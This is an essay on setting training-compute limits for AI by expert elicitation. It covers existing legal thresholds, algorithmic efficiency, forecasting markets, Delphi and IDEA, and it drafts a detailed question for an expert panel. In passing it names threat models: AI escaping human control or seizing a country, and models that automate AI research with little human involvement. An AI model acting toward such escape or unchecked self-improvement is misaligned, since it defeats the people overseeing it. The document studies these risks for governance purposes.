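# Asking Experts How Much Training Compute Makes AI Dangerous

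## Why the danger level has to be judged and not measured

Developers train an AI model by having a computer feed a large body of data through the model's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, and change those numbers little by little until the model's output improves. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares FLOP to the distance a car has covered, as opposed to its speed, because FLOP is a total and not a rate. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros)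 would keep about 53,000 such chips busy for a week at full speed.

People estimate training compute in powers of ten because finer figures would not mean much. From 2010 to 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so a factor of two is six months' growth. There is also no standard way of counting. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, called pre-training, and leave out later refinements such as fine-tuning, which typically take about 1% as much compute. The EU's AI Act counts everything up to release, including the compute used to generate artificial training data. The choice matters because refinement, despite using so little compute, can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An expert could usefully say that danger begins somewhere between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, but one who said 3.4 × 10^26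 would be claiming a precision that nobody has.

A compute limit draws a legal line at some amount of training compute. Its appeal is mostly practical. A developer knows the amount before training starts, because a run costing millions of dollars needs planning, and a cloud company can check it without seeing how the model works. Small firms and university groups fall far below any line near frontier scale, meaning the training compute of the largest or most capable models of the day.

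Most existing rules use the compute threshold as a filter, so a developer whose model is above it has to notify the authorities and test the model. Heim and Koessler think compute should be used only as a filter, and that the threshold should be higher when its consequences are stricter. Some proposed treaties would instead ban training above the threshold. If a filter's threshold is wrong, developers do some unnecessary paperwork or some models that should have been examined are missed. Getting the threshold right matters much more for a ban, because an error would either forbid useful models or permit the one the ban was meant to stop.

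### Where the existing numbers came from

The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. According to Scharre (2023), who attended a briefing by an administration official, the 10^26 figure was meant to exclude existing models but cover the next generation. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary and compared it with the roughly 2 × 10^25 operations rumoured for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but California's legislature had already put the same figure into Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and later put it into Senate Bill 53, which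 became law in 2025. The next generation has been slow to reach the threshold, at least at one company. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. A model above it counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. Providers of such models must evaluate them, mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The choice of number is only indirectly based on danger. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* accordingly describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, one that can change as the state of the art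 advances.

*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected, since many had already spent over $10 million on a training run and very few had spent $100 million. Two years later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's compute threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had already lobbied to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Easing that burden may be a good reason to raise the threshold, but it isn't evidence about how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

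*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, ban further training of existing models above 10^23, and require approval and monitoring for anything above 10^22. The researchers acknowledge that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". They set the limits low because they think setting them too high could be an irreversible mistake.

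The 10^24 line that Scher and colleagues propose is a little under the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the line by then. They expect models below it to be safe given the methods of 2025, and they want to leave some room for those methods to improve. They chose 10^22 because reaching it takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000, so a hobbyist would not cross it by accident. They say that their numbers are best guesses and need further study. They do at least consider danger, but only as a single figure based on their own expectation.

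Other drafters expect otherwise. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four leave the level open, and the other four would ban training above 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP. One of the two at 10^27 is Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which would also require registration of runs from 10^25 FLOP upwards. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, a difference equal to five years of growth in training compute at the historical rate.

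### Why no experiment settles it

For some abilities, researchers can find the level of training compute at which the ability appears by testing a series of models of increasing size. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Danger-onset compute is the smallest training compute at which a model with a stated dangerous capability can be made, given the methods of a stated year. Nobody has observed an AI system escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, and the direct way to find out how much compute that takes is to build the model that a compute limit is meant to prevent. Lesser dangers, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, can be tested for, but people disagree about what the results imply outside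 the laboratory.

Heim and Koessler explain why extrapolating from smaller, safer models is of limited help. More training compute lowers a model's loss (the error in its predictions) so regularly that researchers call the relationship a scaling law. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, but unevenly. Some abilities seem to arrive in jumps, and on a few tasks larger models do worse before they do better. Some researchers attribute the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but that scoring often fits the task, since an attack on a power grid, for example, either works or fails. Actual harm also depends on factors other than capability, including who wants to do harm and how good the defences are. Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of training compute, conclude that it is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

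Even a correct measurement would go out of date, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute produces, keeps rising. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year; in the law-journal article, it halves every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold a year. At the faster rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, so a model still under MIRI's ban could match one that today would be well over the EU's line. Progress is also uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists unverified assumptions behind the EU threshold, including that it will remain a useful boundary, that developers' training compute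 can be reliably measured or reported, and that the threshold separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly. They limit compute instead because no one can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do.

### What experts have said about compute thresholds

The remaining option is to ask experts. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this for the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Oxford University in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. In the autumn of 2024 they invited 379 experts, mostly from the OECD's AI network, and 166 took part. The questionnaire had 98 statements, each with a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2).

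Respondents were divided on whether some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute. The mean score was 0.28, and their answers varied more than on any other statement in the survey. They did agree that compute should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20). They agreed less strongly that it should be used to pick out systems for further scrutiny (0.68), with the private sector slightly against (−0.17) and everyone else in favour (0.79). They tended to oppose a single compute threshold (−0.53) and only slightly favoured two or more (0.24). These last two statements also drew the most "I don't know" answers in the survey, at 12.4% and 13.7%.

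The questionnaire offered two grounds for justifying a compute threshold: the compute used to train existing models, and scaling laws. Respondents were lukewarm about scaling laws (0.31). The questionnaire included no statement that the threshold should be based on experts' estimates of where danger begins. Respondents did, however, give modest support (0.63) to basing risk thresholds, which set how much risk is acceptable, on expert opinion.

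None of the 98 statements mentions a level in FLOP or requires respondents to give one. The survey is therefore decent evidence on what experts want compute thresholds to do, though the sample leaned towards people who already advise governments on AI. It provides no estimate of the compute level at which danger begins, and no reanalysis could extract one, because ratings of agreement can't be converted into FLOP. Any direct forecast of that level has to come from elsewhere. Respondents did want explicit arguments for why systems above a threshold would pose severe risks (1.42) and some allowance for uncertainty, such as safety margins (1.38), and a forecast might supply both.

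### What the elicitation methods share

A sensible safety margin depends on how wrong the best guess might be, so the best guess alone is not enough to set one. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements. To show how uncertain they are, experts give more than one number, typically several quantiles. A quantile is the value below which the expert puts a stated share of the probability.

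For a ban, the low quantiles of an expert's estimate matter most. Suppose an expert sees a 5% chance that danger begins below 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a 50% chance that it begins below 10^27 and a 95% chance that it begins below 10^30. If a government banned training only above 10^27, this expert would see even odds that some dangerous training remained legal. A second expert with the same median, but who sees a 5% chance that danger begins below 10^23, would disagree sharply with the first about whether MIRI's 10^24 threshold is cautious enough.

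Whether to believe an expert's quantiles depends on calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often things happen. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth falls between the 5% and 95% points nine times in ten. One question can't show this, since a miss may just be the tenth case. Ten questions give some evidence, because a well-calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1.3% of the time if the questions are independent. Calibration alone isn't enough reason to believe the quantiles, since anybody can achieve it on 90% ranges by making nine of them absurdly wide and the tenth absurdly narrow. Danger-onset compute is a single quantity whose true value may never be known, so any evidence about calibration has to come from other questions.

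The organisers then have to combine the experts' answers, by arithmetic or by discussion. The simplest arithmetic is the linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If one expert gives a 40% chance that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP and another gives 2%, a pool with equal weights gives 21%. Averaging the experts' best guesses can mislead more easily. The ordinary average of 10^25 and 10^29 is about 5 × 10^28, which the lower guess barely affects, while the midpoint in powers of ten is 10^27, fifty times smaller. Discussion lets experts share evidence, so the second expert may revise the 2% after learning of a test result the first had in mind, but may also revise it because the first is more senior.

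The main methods combine experts' judgements in different ways. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over one or more further rounds. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts also begin with private judgements, but then meet with a facilitator to settle on one probability distribution. Cooke's classical model, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, combines the answers by formula, weighting experts by their scores on test questions whose answers the organisers know. Forecasting tournaments put the same questions to many people, score the answers as outcomes become known, and usually combine the forecasts by formula.

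## Writing a question that experts can answer

All of these methods begin with a written question, and none of them can make up for a bad one. "How much training compute makes AI dangerous?" is a bad question because it leaves "dangerous" undefined. One expert may answer 10^25 FLOP while thinking of a chatbot that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Another may answer 10^29 FLOP while thinking of a system that seizes control of a country. The average of their answers would not be a meaningful estimate for either danger.

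### The clarity test

Decision analysts use the clarity test, devised by Ronald Howard, one of the founders of their field, to check whether a question is clear enough to answer. The test involves an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every event and every measurable quantity, past, present and future, but has no judgement. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what anything in it means. "How many people will die of influenza in France in 2030?" comes close, though the clairvoyant might ask whether to count people who catch influenza and then die of pneumonia. A question about when AI becomes "dangerous" fails, because the clairvoyant could list everything an AI system will ever do and everyone it will ever hurt, but would still have to ask what counts as dangerous.

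A question needs to be precise even if a probability is only one person's degree of belief, because no one can check a 5% chance of something vague against what happens. Granger Morgan, who teaches uncertainty analysis at Carnegie Mellon University, holds that view of probability and still insists on the test.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which relies heavily on expert judgement, has a more practical version of the clairvoyant test. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* counts a quantity as well defined if someone could describe an experiment or procedure that would, in principle, determine its value with certainty. Danger-onset compute needs this version because it depends on what somebody *could* build with a given amount of compute. Perhaps nobody will ever try, so a clairvoyant who knows only what happens may not know the value. The experiment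 can be extremely expensive or reckless, since nobody has to run it. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* adds that the question should specify the time, conditions and units, and preferably concern something the expert is used to thinking about.

*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* cites evidence that slightly rephrasing a question changes numerical answers by 4 to 15%. That would be trivial for training compute, where answers can differ a thousandfold. Missing detail is a bigger problem, because it leaves experts to fill in the conditions for themselves. When one group of researchers consulted experts about Campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, they described the processing of broiler chickens at length so that everyone would be estimating for the same chickens. A panel on training compute needs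 an equally thorough description, and there are more details to settle.

### Deciding what counts

The organisers have to start by defining the capability. Help with biological weapons is easier to test for than the ability to escape human control, but it is the wrong capability if the limit is meant to prevent superintelligence. The organisers could borrow a threshold from an AI company's safety policy, but even those thresholds can be ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions since September 2023 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need at different levels of capability. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the growth of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, and five weeks later version 3.1 specified the growth of capabilities. Doubling researchers'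 productivity might speed up that growth by much less, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same number of chips.

Question writers also need to say whether they mean possible or actual harm. Actual harm does better on the clarity test, because the clairvoyant can count deaths. But it depends on much besides the model, and a very dangerous model that never leaves a locked building would cause none. A limit on training acts on the model, so it is better to ask about a capability, and to ask separately how likely that capability is to lead to harm.

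The first model to show a capability may have been trained with more compute than necessary, perhaps ten times more if the company was rich and in a hurry. The minimum matters for a ban, because one dangerous model below the limit is enough to defeat it. Two runs with the same compute can turn out differently, and if enough teams try, one of them will get lucky, so a question about the minimum has to specify how often an attempt must succeed. It also has to specify whose methods the team may use. Unpublished methods at a leading company could be well ahead of published ones, and a government that worries about its own leading companies should assume the best methods that exist.

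A question written for a body that limits training should ask about a model with its safeguards off. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers for its more dangerous models: control over who gets access, filters that work while the model is answering, slower monitoring afterwards, and a search for new ways around the other layers. With the safeguards on, an expert has to guess how good the filters are as well as how capable the model is. Anyone who steals the model's parameters can also run it without the filters.

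Counting the compute has become harder since developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. This has produced "reasoning models", which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that every model that set a new high for overall capability between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model. If the question counts only pre-training, experts can lower their answers as far as they like by assuming more reinforcement learning afterwards. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, also complicates the count, because a small model can gain abilities from a large one whose compute isn't included in the small one's total. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates of efficiency for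 this reason. The safest rule is to count all the compute, including the stronger model's. If the law counts differently, the question should follow the law so that the answers can be compared with the legal limit.

What a model can do depends on how much compute the user spends running it, as well as on its training compute. An expert who imagines spending $10 on a task will have different capabilities in mind from one who imagines spending $10 million, so the question needs to cap how much the user can spend. It also needs to specify that the model's testers are competent. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

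### Fixing the year

An expert's answer also depends on which year's methods they assume, which can easily matter more than any of the other choices. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then estimated how much capability extra compute adds, using three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They attributed the improvement that compute did not explain to better methods. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls sixfold a year.

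If danger-onset compute is D today and falls by a factor of g each year, it will be D/g^t in t years. With g = 6, 10^27 FLOP today becomes 10^27/36, or about 2.8 × 10^25, in two years. An expert who answers 10^27 with the methods of December 2026 in mind therefore agrees with one who answers 2.8 × 10^25 with those of December 2028 in mind. If neither mentions the year, they seem to disagree by a factor of 36. The choice of year also moves the answer from ten times California's legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP to well below it.

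The rate is very uncertain. Across the three LLaMA families, the estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year. The high figures come mostly from LLaMA 3.1, which Ho and colleagues distrust but could find no strong reason to exclude. They get a fall of about ninefold a year if they follow the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models. The most efficient methods are the relevant ones for a minimum.

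| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | What 10^27 FLOP today is equivalent to in two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ho and colleagues, low end | 10^27 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 50-fold | Ho and colleagues, high end | 4 × 10^23 |

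The calculation assumes that methods improve equally fast at every scale. Ho and colleagues say that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, and that they lack the data to check. Organisers should therefore ask experts about both years instead of converting answers for one year to the other at a standard rate. The ratio between an expert's two answers roughly indicates the rate that expert has in mind, which the other experts can then challenge.

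### What forecasters have answered so far

No published study appears to have used a structured procedure to ask a panel of experts how much training compute makes AI dangerous. The most direct attempts are two questions on forecasting websites, each with fewer than ten participants.

Manifold has a play-money market called *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?* ASL-3 is one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, and its safeguards are mainly meant to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Traders choose between round figures, each about three times the one before. The six who took part gave a 30% chance to 10^27 FLOP and 26% to 3 × 10^26. In November 2025 the market's creator picked Claude Opus 4.5 as the first ASL-3 model, unless somebody argued convincingly for another. The market still can't resolve because no credible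 figure for the model's training compute has appeared.

The wording does fairly well on the clarity test. It specifies version 1.0 of Anthropic's standard, counts FLOP the way the research group Epoch AI does, and provides for a poll if people disagree about what is credible. The weak point is the event itself, because a model gets ASL-3 safeguards when a company judges them appropriate, and the creator found Anthropic's published reports "fairly confusing" about which models had qualified. If Opus 4.5 does have the capability that the safeguards are for, its training compute would be an upper bound on danger-onset compute with 2025 methods. Anthropic managed it with that much, and somebody else might have managed with less, though the market doesn't help estimate how much less.

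The other question is on Metaculus, a site that collects and scores forecasts. In *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* (2023), forecasters estimate the compute of the largest training run before the first year in which gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, grows by more than 30%. Normal growth is around 3%, so growth of 30% would suggest that machines had taken over much of the work. In July 2025 the median of seven forecasters was 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, with half of the probability between 6.9 × 10^27 and 1.6 × 10^31. By June 2026 the question had eight forecasters and a median of 5.5 × 10^30, with a range from 4.1 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^39.

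The median rose 37-fold in eleven months. In a group that small, one new forecaster or a couple of revised forecasts could explain the rise, so it is very weak evidence that informed opinion has changed. The July forecast also gave a 3% chance to figures below 10^25, which GPT-4 had probably passed by 2023, so some of the forecasts may have been old.

Asking more experts wouldn't fix a problem with the question's wording. The size of the largest training run before an event depends on when the event happens as well as on what it requires. If training runs keep growing at the historical rate, a forecaster who expects explosive economic growth five years later than another will give an answer about a thousand times higher, even if they agree on what AI needs to cause it. The economy may also take years to respond to a new model, while developers keep training larger ones. Explosive growth is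 also not the same as danger, since an AI catastrophe could come first and prevent the growth, or the growth could come without a catastrophe.

A pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute is closer to a proper elicitation, though it concerns a different quantity. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports the views of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) on whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The organisers defined progress as growth in "effective compute". The growth between an earlier model and a later, better one is how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the later model with the methods of the earlier one's time, given about three months to adapt those methods. For example, if the later model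 used twice the compute and its methods halved the compute needed, effective compute grew fourfold.

The organisers still had to define "matched". They left that decision to an imaginary panel of experts, who would compare the models' economic value. This helps because a clairvoyant could know what the panel would decide, even if the panel has to use judgement. But the participants' written reasons suggested that some of them understood the terms differently, although METR and its partner had worked on the wording with outside experts. Any panel on danger-onset compute should have a few people try the question first and explain in their own words what they think it means.

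### Danger that may already have begun

By one company's definition, AI may already have become dangerous. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November before the company sold shares to the public, told investors that Anthropic had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a company can meet the threshold if AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration. The company need only "observe or expect" this. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest model, had put that model below the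 threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain.

Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal data found it hard to say whether the line had been crossed. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic kept confidential could be read in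 several ways.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A definition can therefore place the start of danger in the past even though nothing terrible has happened.

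This threshold would be a poor choice for a panel on compute. It measures the pace of progress at a whole company, with many models, thousands of chips and a research staff, so it doesn't correspond to any one model's training compute. A company can also meet the threshold by expecting to reach that pace, in which case the model responsible may not exist yet.

Other definitions concern a single model, and some existing model may already satisfy them, so the question is partly about the past. Experts are then uncertain about what today's models can do and how much compute went into them, and a better test or a published figure could reduce that uncertainty at any time. They should also put substantial probability on amounts of compute below those of today's largest training runs. They still couldn't simply look up the answer in a developer's records, because the developer was trying to build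 the best model it could, not a dangerous one with as little compute as possible.

### A complete question

Under Anthropic's policy, a model also reaches the same threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This criterion suits a panel better because it describes a capability of one model. It is also close to what the proposed bans are meant to prevent, since a company with such a model could use it to build still stronger ones with hardly any human involvement. According to Zinner, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 says that the model does not seem close to this capability. The cost condition also limits how much compute anyone can use to run the model.

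The question below defines that capability through an experiment and uses METR's allowance of three months for adapting the methods. Experts can answer that no amount of compute would be enough, because those who think so would otherwise have to give an absurdly large number. Their quantiles apply only if some amount would be enough. If an expert sees a 20% chance that none would, the 5% point in part (b) corresponds to 4% of the total probability, which is 5% of the remaining 80%.

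Part (c) changes only the year of the methods. If the model also had data from 2028, it could beat a company from 2026 because its training data included two more years of published research.

The question is long, and no expert will have thought about twin companies before. It also covers only one danger, so a government worried about biological weapons would need another question. The organisers would have to attach the tests and make them hard enough that neither company could get full marks.

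> On 31 December 2026 a laboratory obtains every training method and all the training data in use at any AI developer, published or not. It picks a compute budget, spends three months adapting the methods to it, and trains ten models independently. The budget covers every operation in training, including reinforcement learning, generating training data, and training any other model whose outputs the new model learns from. The laboratory does not teach the models to refuse requests, and it tests them without filters. To test a model, the laboratory makes two identical copies of the AI company whose best model scores highest on the attached tests on 31 December 2026. In the first, the research scientists and engineers keep working with the AI tools they have on that date. In the second, the new model does all their work, and running it costs no more than those staff and their tools. Both copies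 have the same chips for experiments, and neither has seen the tests. The new model passes if, after twelve months, the second company's best model scores at least as high as the first's. (a) What is the probability that no budget up to 10^35 FLOP would be enough for at least five of the ten models to pass? (b) Assuming some budget up to 10^35 FLOP would be enough, what is the smallest such budget? Give five amounts in FLOP that you think the true figure has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being below. (c) What would your answers to (a) and (b) be if the laboratory had the training methods of 31 December 2028, but the training data, the two companies and the tests stayed as they were on 31 December 2026?

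## Delphi and IDEA: separate estimates, feedback, revision

Once the question is written, the organisers need a panel to answer it, and the panel's members need to share what they know without simply deferring to whoever is most senior. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to have experts share their knowledge anonymously and in writing. IDEA, a later variant, adds a short conversation.

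### A Delphi study step by step

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used Delphi to ask 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They defined an expert as anyone with two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. They emailed people from a database and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people they invited in these two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or heard about the survey through professional networks.

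In September 2025 the experts answered an online questionnaire separately. For each risk in their own field, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They could also give reasons. In October the organisers sent back histograms of the group's answers, the experts' comments with names removed, and summaries generated by a language model. The experts could then revise their earlier answers, which were already filled in and stayed the same unless they changed them. The organisers repeated this in November, and 214 experts finished all three rounds.

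Delphi organisers should decide in advance what counts as consensus and when to stop, either after a fixed number of rounds or once the answers change by less than a stated amount. Otherwise they can choose the definition or stopping point that gives the answer they like. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it as 90% of answers falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with a majority exactly on the median. The required majority is over 60% in their main text but over 50% in their supplement. They had no consensus rule for the probabilities of harm, which they averaged.

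On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or designing weapons, the average estimate was 21.5%, or 12% with cost-effective precautions. These numbers are probably too high to take literally. A $100 billion financial loss counted as a catastrophe, as did a million deaths, and people who volunteer to answer questions about AI risk in their own specialty are likely to be more worried than most. The questionnaire had no questions about training compute, so the study is useful here mainly because it shows that a large Delphi on AI is feasible.

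However, a Delphi study is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a typical duration of three to four months for three rounds, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 1.8 in four months. A panel's answer about the methods of December 2026 would still be valid in April 2027, but it would no longer describe the methods developers were using.

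### IDEA and its four-step question

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. The experts look into the question and give private estimates. A facilitator shows them how their estimates compare, and they discuss what the question means, what evidence they have and why the truth might be at either extreme. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these by formula, usually with equal weights. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, says that five to nine experts are enough, whether they meet in person or remotely.

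IDEA also has its own way of asking for a number. For the smallest compute budget that would be enough to produce a dangerous model, the four steps would be:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible figure?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible figure?
3. Realistically, what is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest figures?

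The fourth step exists because people asked directly for a 90% range usually make it too narrow. With IDEA, experts choose their own range and say how confident they are in it, and the organisers then stretch or shrink it to 90%. Suppose an expert gives a low estimate of 10^25 FLOP, a high estimate of 10^28 and a best estimate of 10^27, with 60% confidence. The organisers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. They have to measure that distance in powers of ten, because in ordinary FLOP the lower end would be negative. The resulting range is 10^24 to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

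The expert in this example never mentioned 10^24, which happens to be the level above which MIRI would ban training. That figure comes from assuming that the expert's uncertainty grows linearly. The organisers should therefore show experts their stretched ranges and let them object. Hemming and colleagues did this and found that stretching had changed some answers substantially.

Many Delphi studies aim for consensus, but IDEA doesn't. Its discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, test reasoning and share evidence, and experts may still disagree afterwards. Keeping that disagreement is useful when setting a compute limit. Suppose eight experts are nearly certain that danger begins above 10^27 FLOP and a ninth is nearly certain that it begins below 10^26. Averaging the nine experts' probabilities with equal weight gives about an 11% chance that it begins below 10^26, which a government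 considering a ban would want to know. If the group had talked the ninth expert into agreeing, the figure would be close to zero.

### A test in which the answers were known

Hemming and colleagues tried IDEA with the Australian Department of Defence, which wanted to predict how many aircraft it would lose if it bought a type it had never flown. The researchers asked 17 questions about the aircraft and 15 seed questions, whose answers they knew or would soon know. They invited 113 people, and 20 completed both rounds. Eleven of these had looked up or already knew the answer to at least one seed question, some because they had misread the instructions. Excluding them left nine experts. The researchers also dropped a duplicate seed question, which left 14.

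Before the discussion, the typical expert's 90% ranges contained the true answer on 5 of 14 questions, while the equal-weight pool's ranges contained it on 13. The pool did better partly because its ranges were about twice as wide. Each expert was too confident in a different answer, and the pool's ranges were wide enough to include all of those answers.

After the discussion, eight of the nine experts gave ranges that contained the true answer on more questions, typically two or three more. Seven of them also had more accurate best estimates. The pooled ranges still contained the true answer on 13 of the 14 questions, and the pooled best estimates were slightly better than before. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging, which only required emailing the experts a spreadsheet.

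The study was small, and the organisers changed some of the seed questions between rounds from ratios, which had confused people, to plain numbers, so some of the improvement may be due to clearer questions. There is also less reason to expect such a good result from a panel on training compute. Averaging helps when experts make different mistakes. If they have all relied on the same few published estimates of compute, they may all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their answers would not remove the error.

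### Who should be on the panel

In the Australian study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted which experts did well, though the best performer hadn't supplied this information. Hemming and colleagues say other studies have found the same, and they recommend recruiting a varied group instead of choosing people by their credentials.

A varied panel of experts can't replace the knowledge of staff at the leading AI companies, who know how much compute their models took and how much their unpublished methods save. Outsiders have to guess, and traders on Manifold couldn't settle even a play-money market about a model that Anthropic had already released. But company staff have a conflict of interest, because a limit would decide what their employers may train, and they often own shares in those companies.

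Their bias could also be towards a low number, since a company that has already trained a model above the proposed limit might be happy to see its competitors held below it. Outsiders can have a stake too, since some have spent years campaigning for or against a limit. Saeri and colleagues list a researcher at MIRI among their contributing authors, many of whom were on the panel. Only 9 of the 227 panellists who stated their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company, so the panel was also short of inside knowledge.

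Saeri and colleagues argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of individual interests. That is reasonable with 272 people. But in a panel of nine, each person has 11% of the weight, and anonymity also stops readers from checking whether company employees gave systematically different answers. The organisers should at least publish the result with and without those employees' answers.

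It would be better still for company staff to supply only the compute figures and for people with no financial stake to make the estimates. Staff could give their figures to the facilitator in confidence, and the facilitator could pass them to the panel as ranges. Companies might refuse to cooperate, but a government serious enough to consider a ban could require them to.

### From test scores to harm

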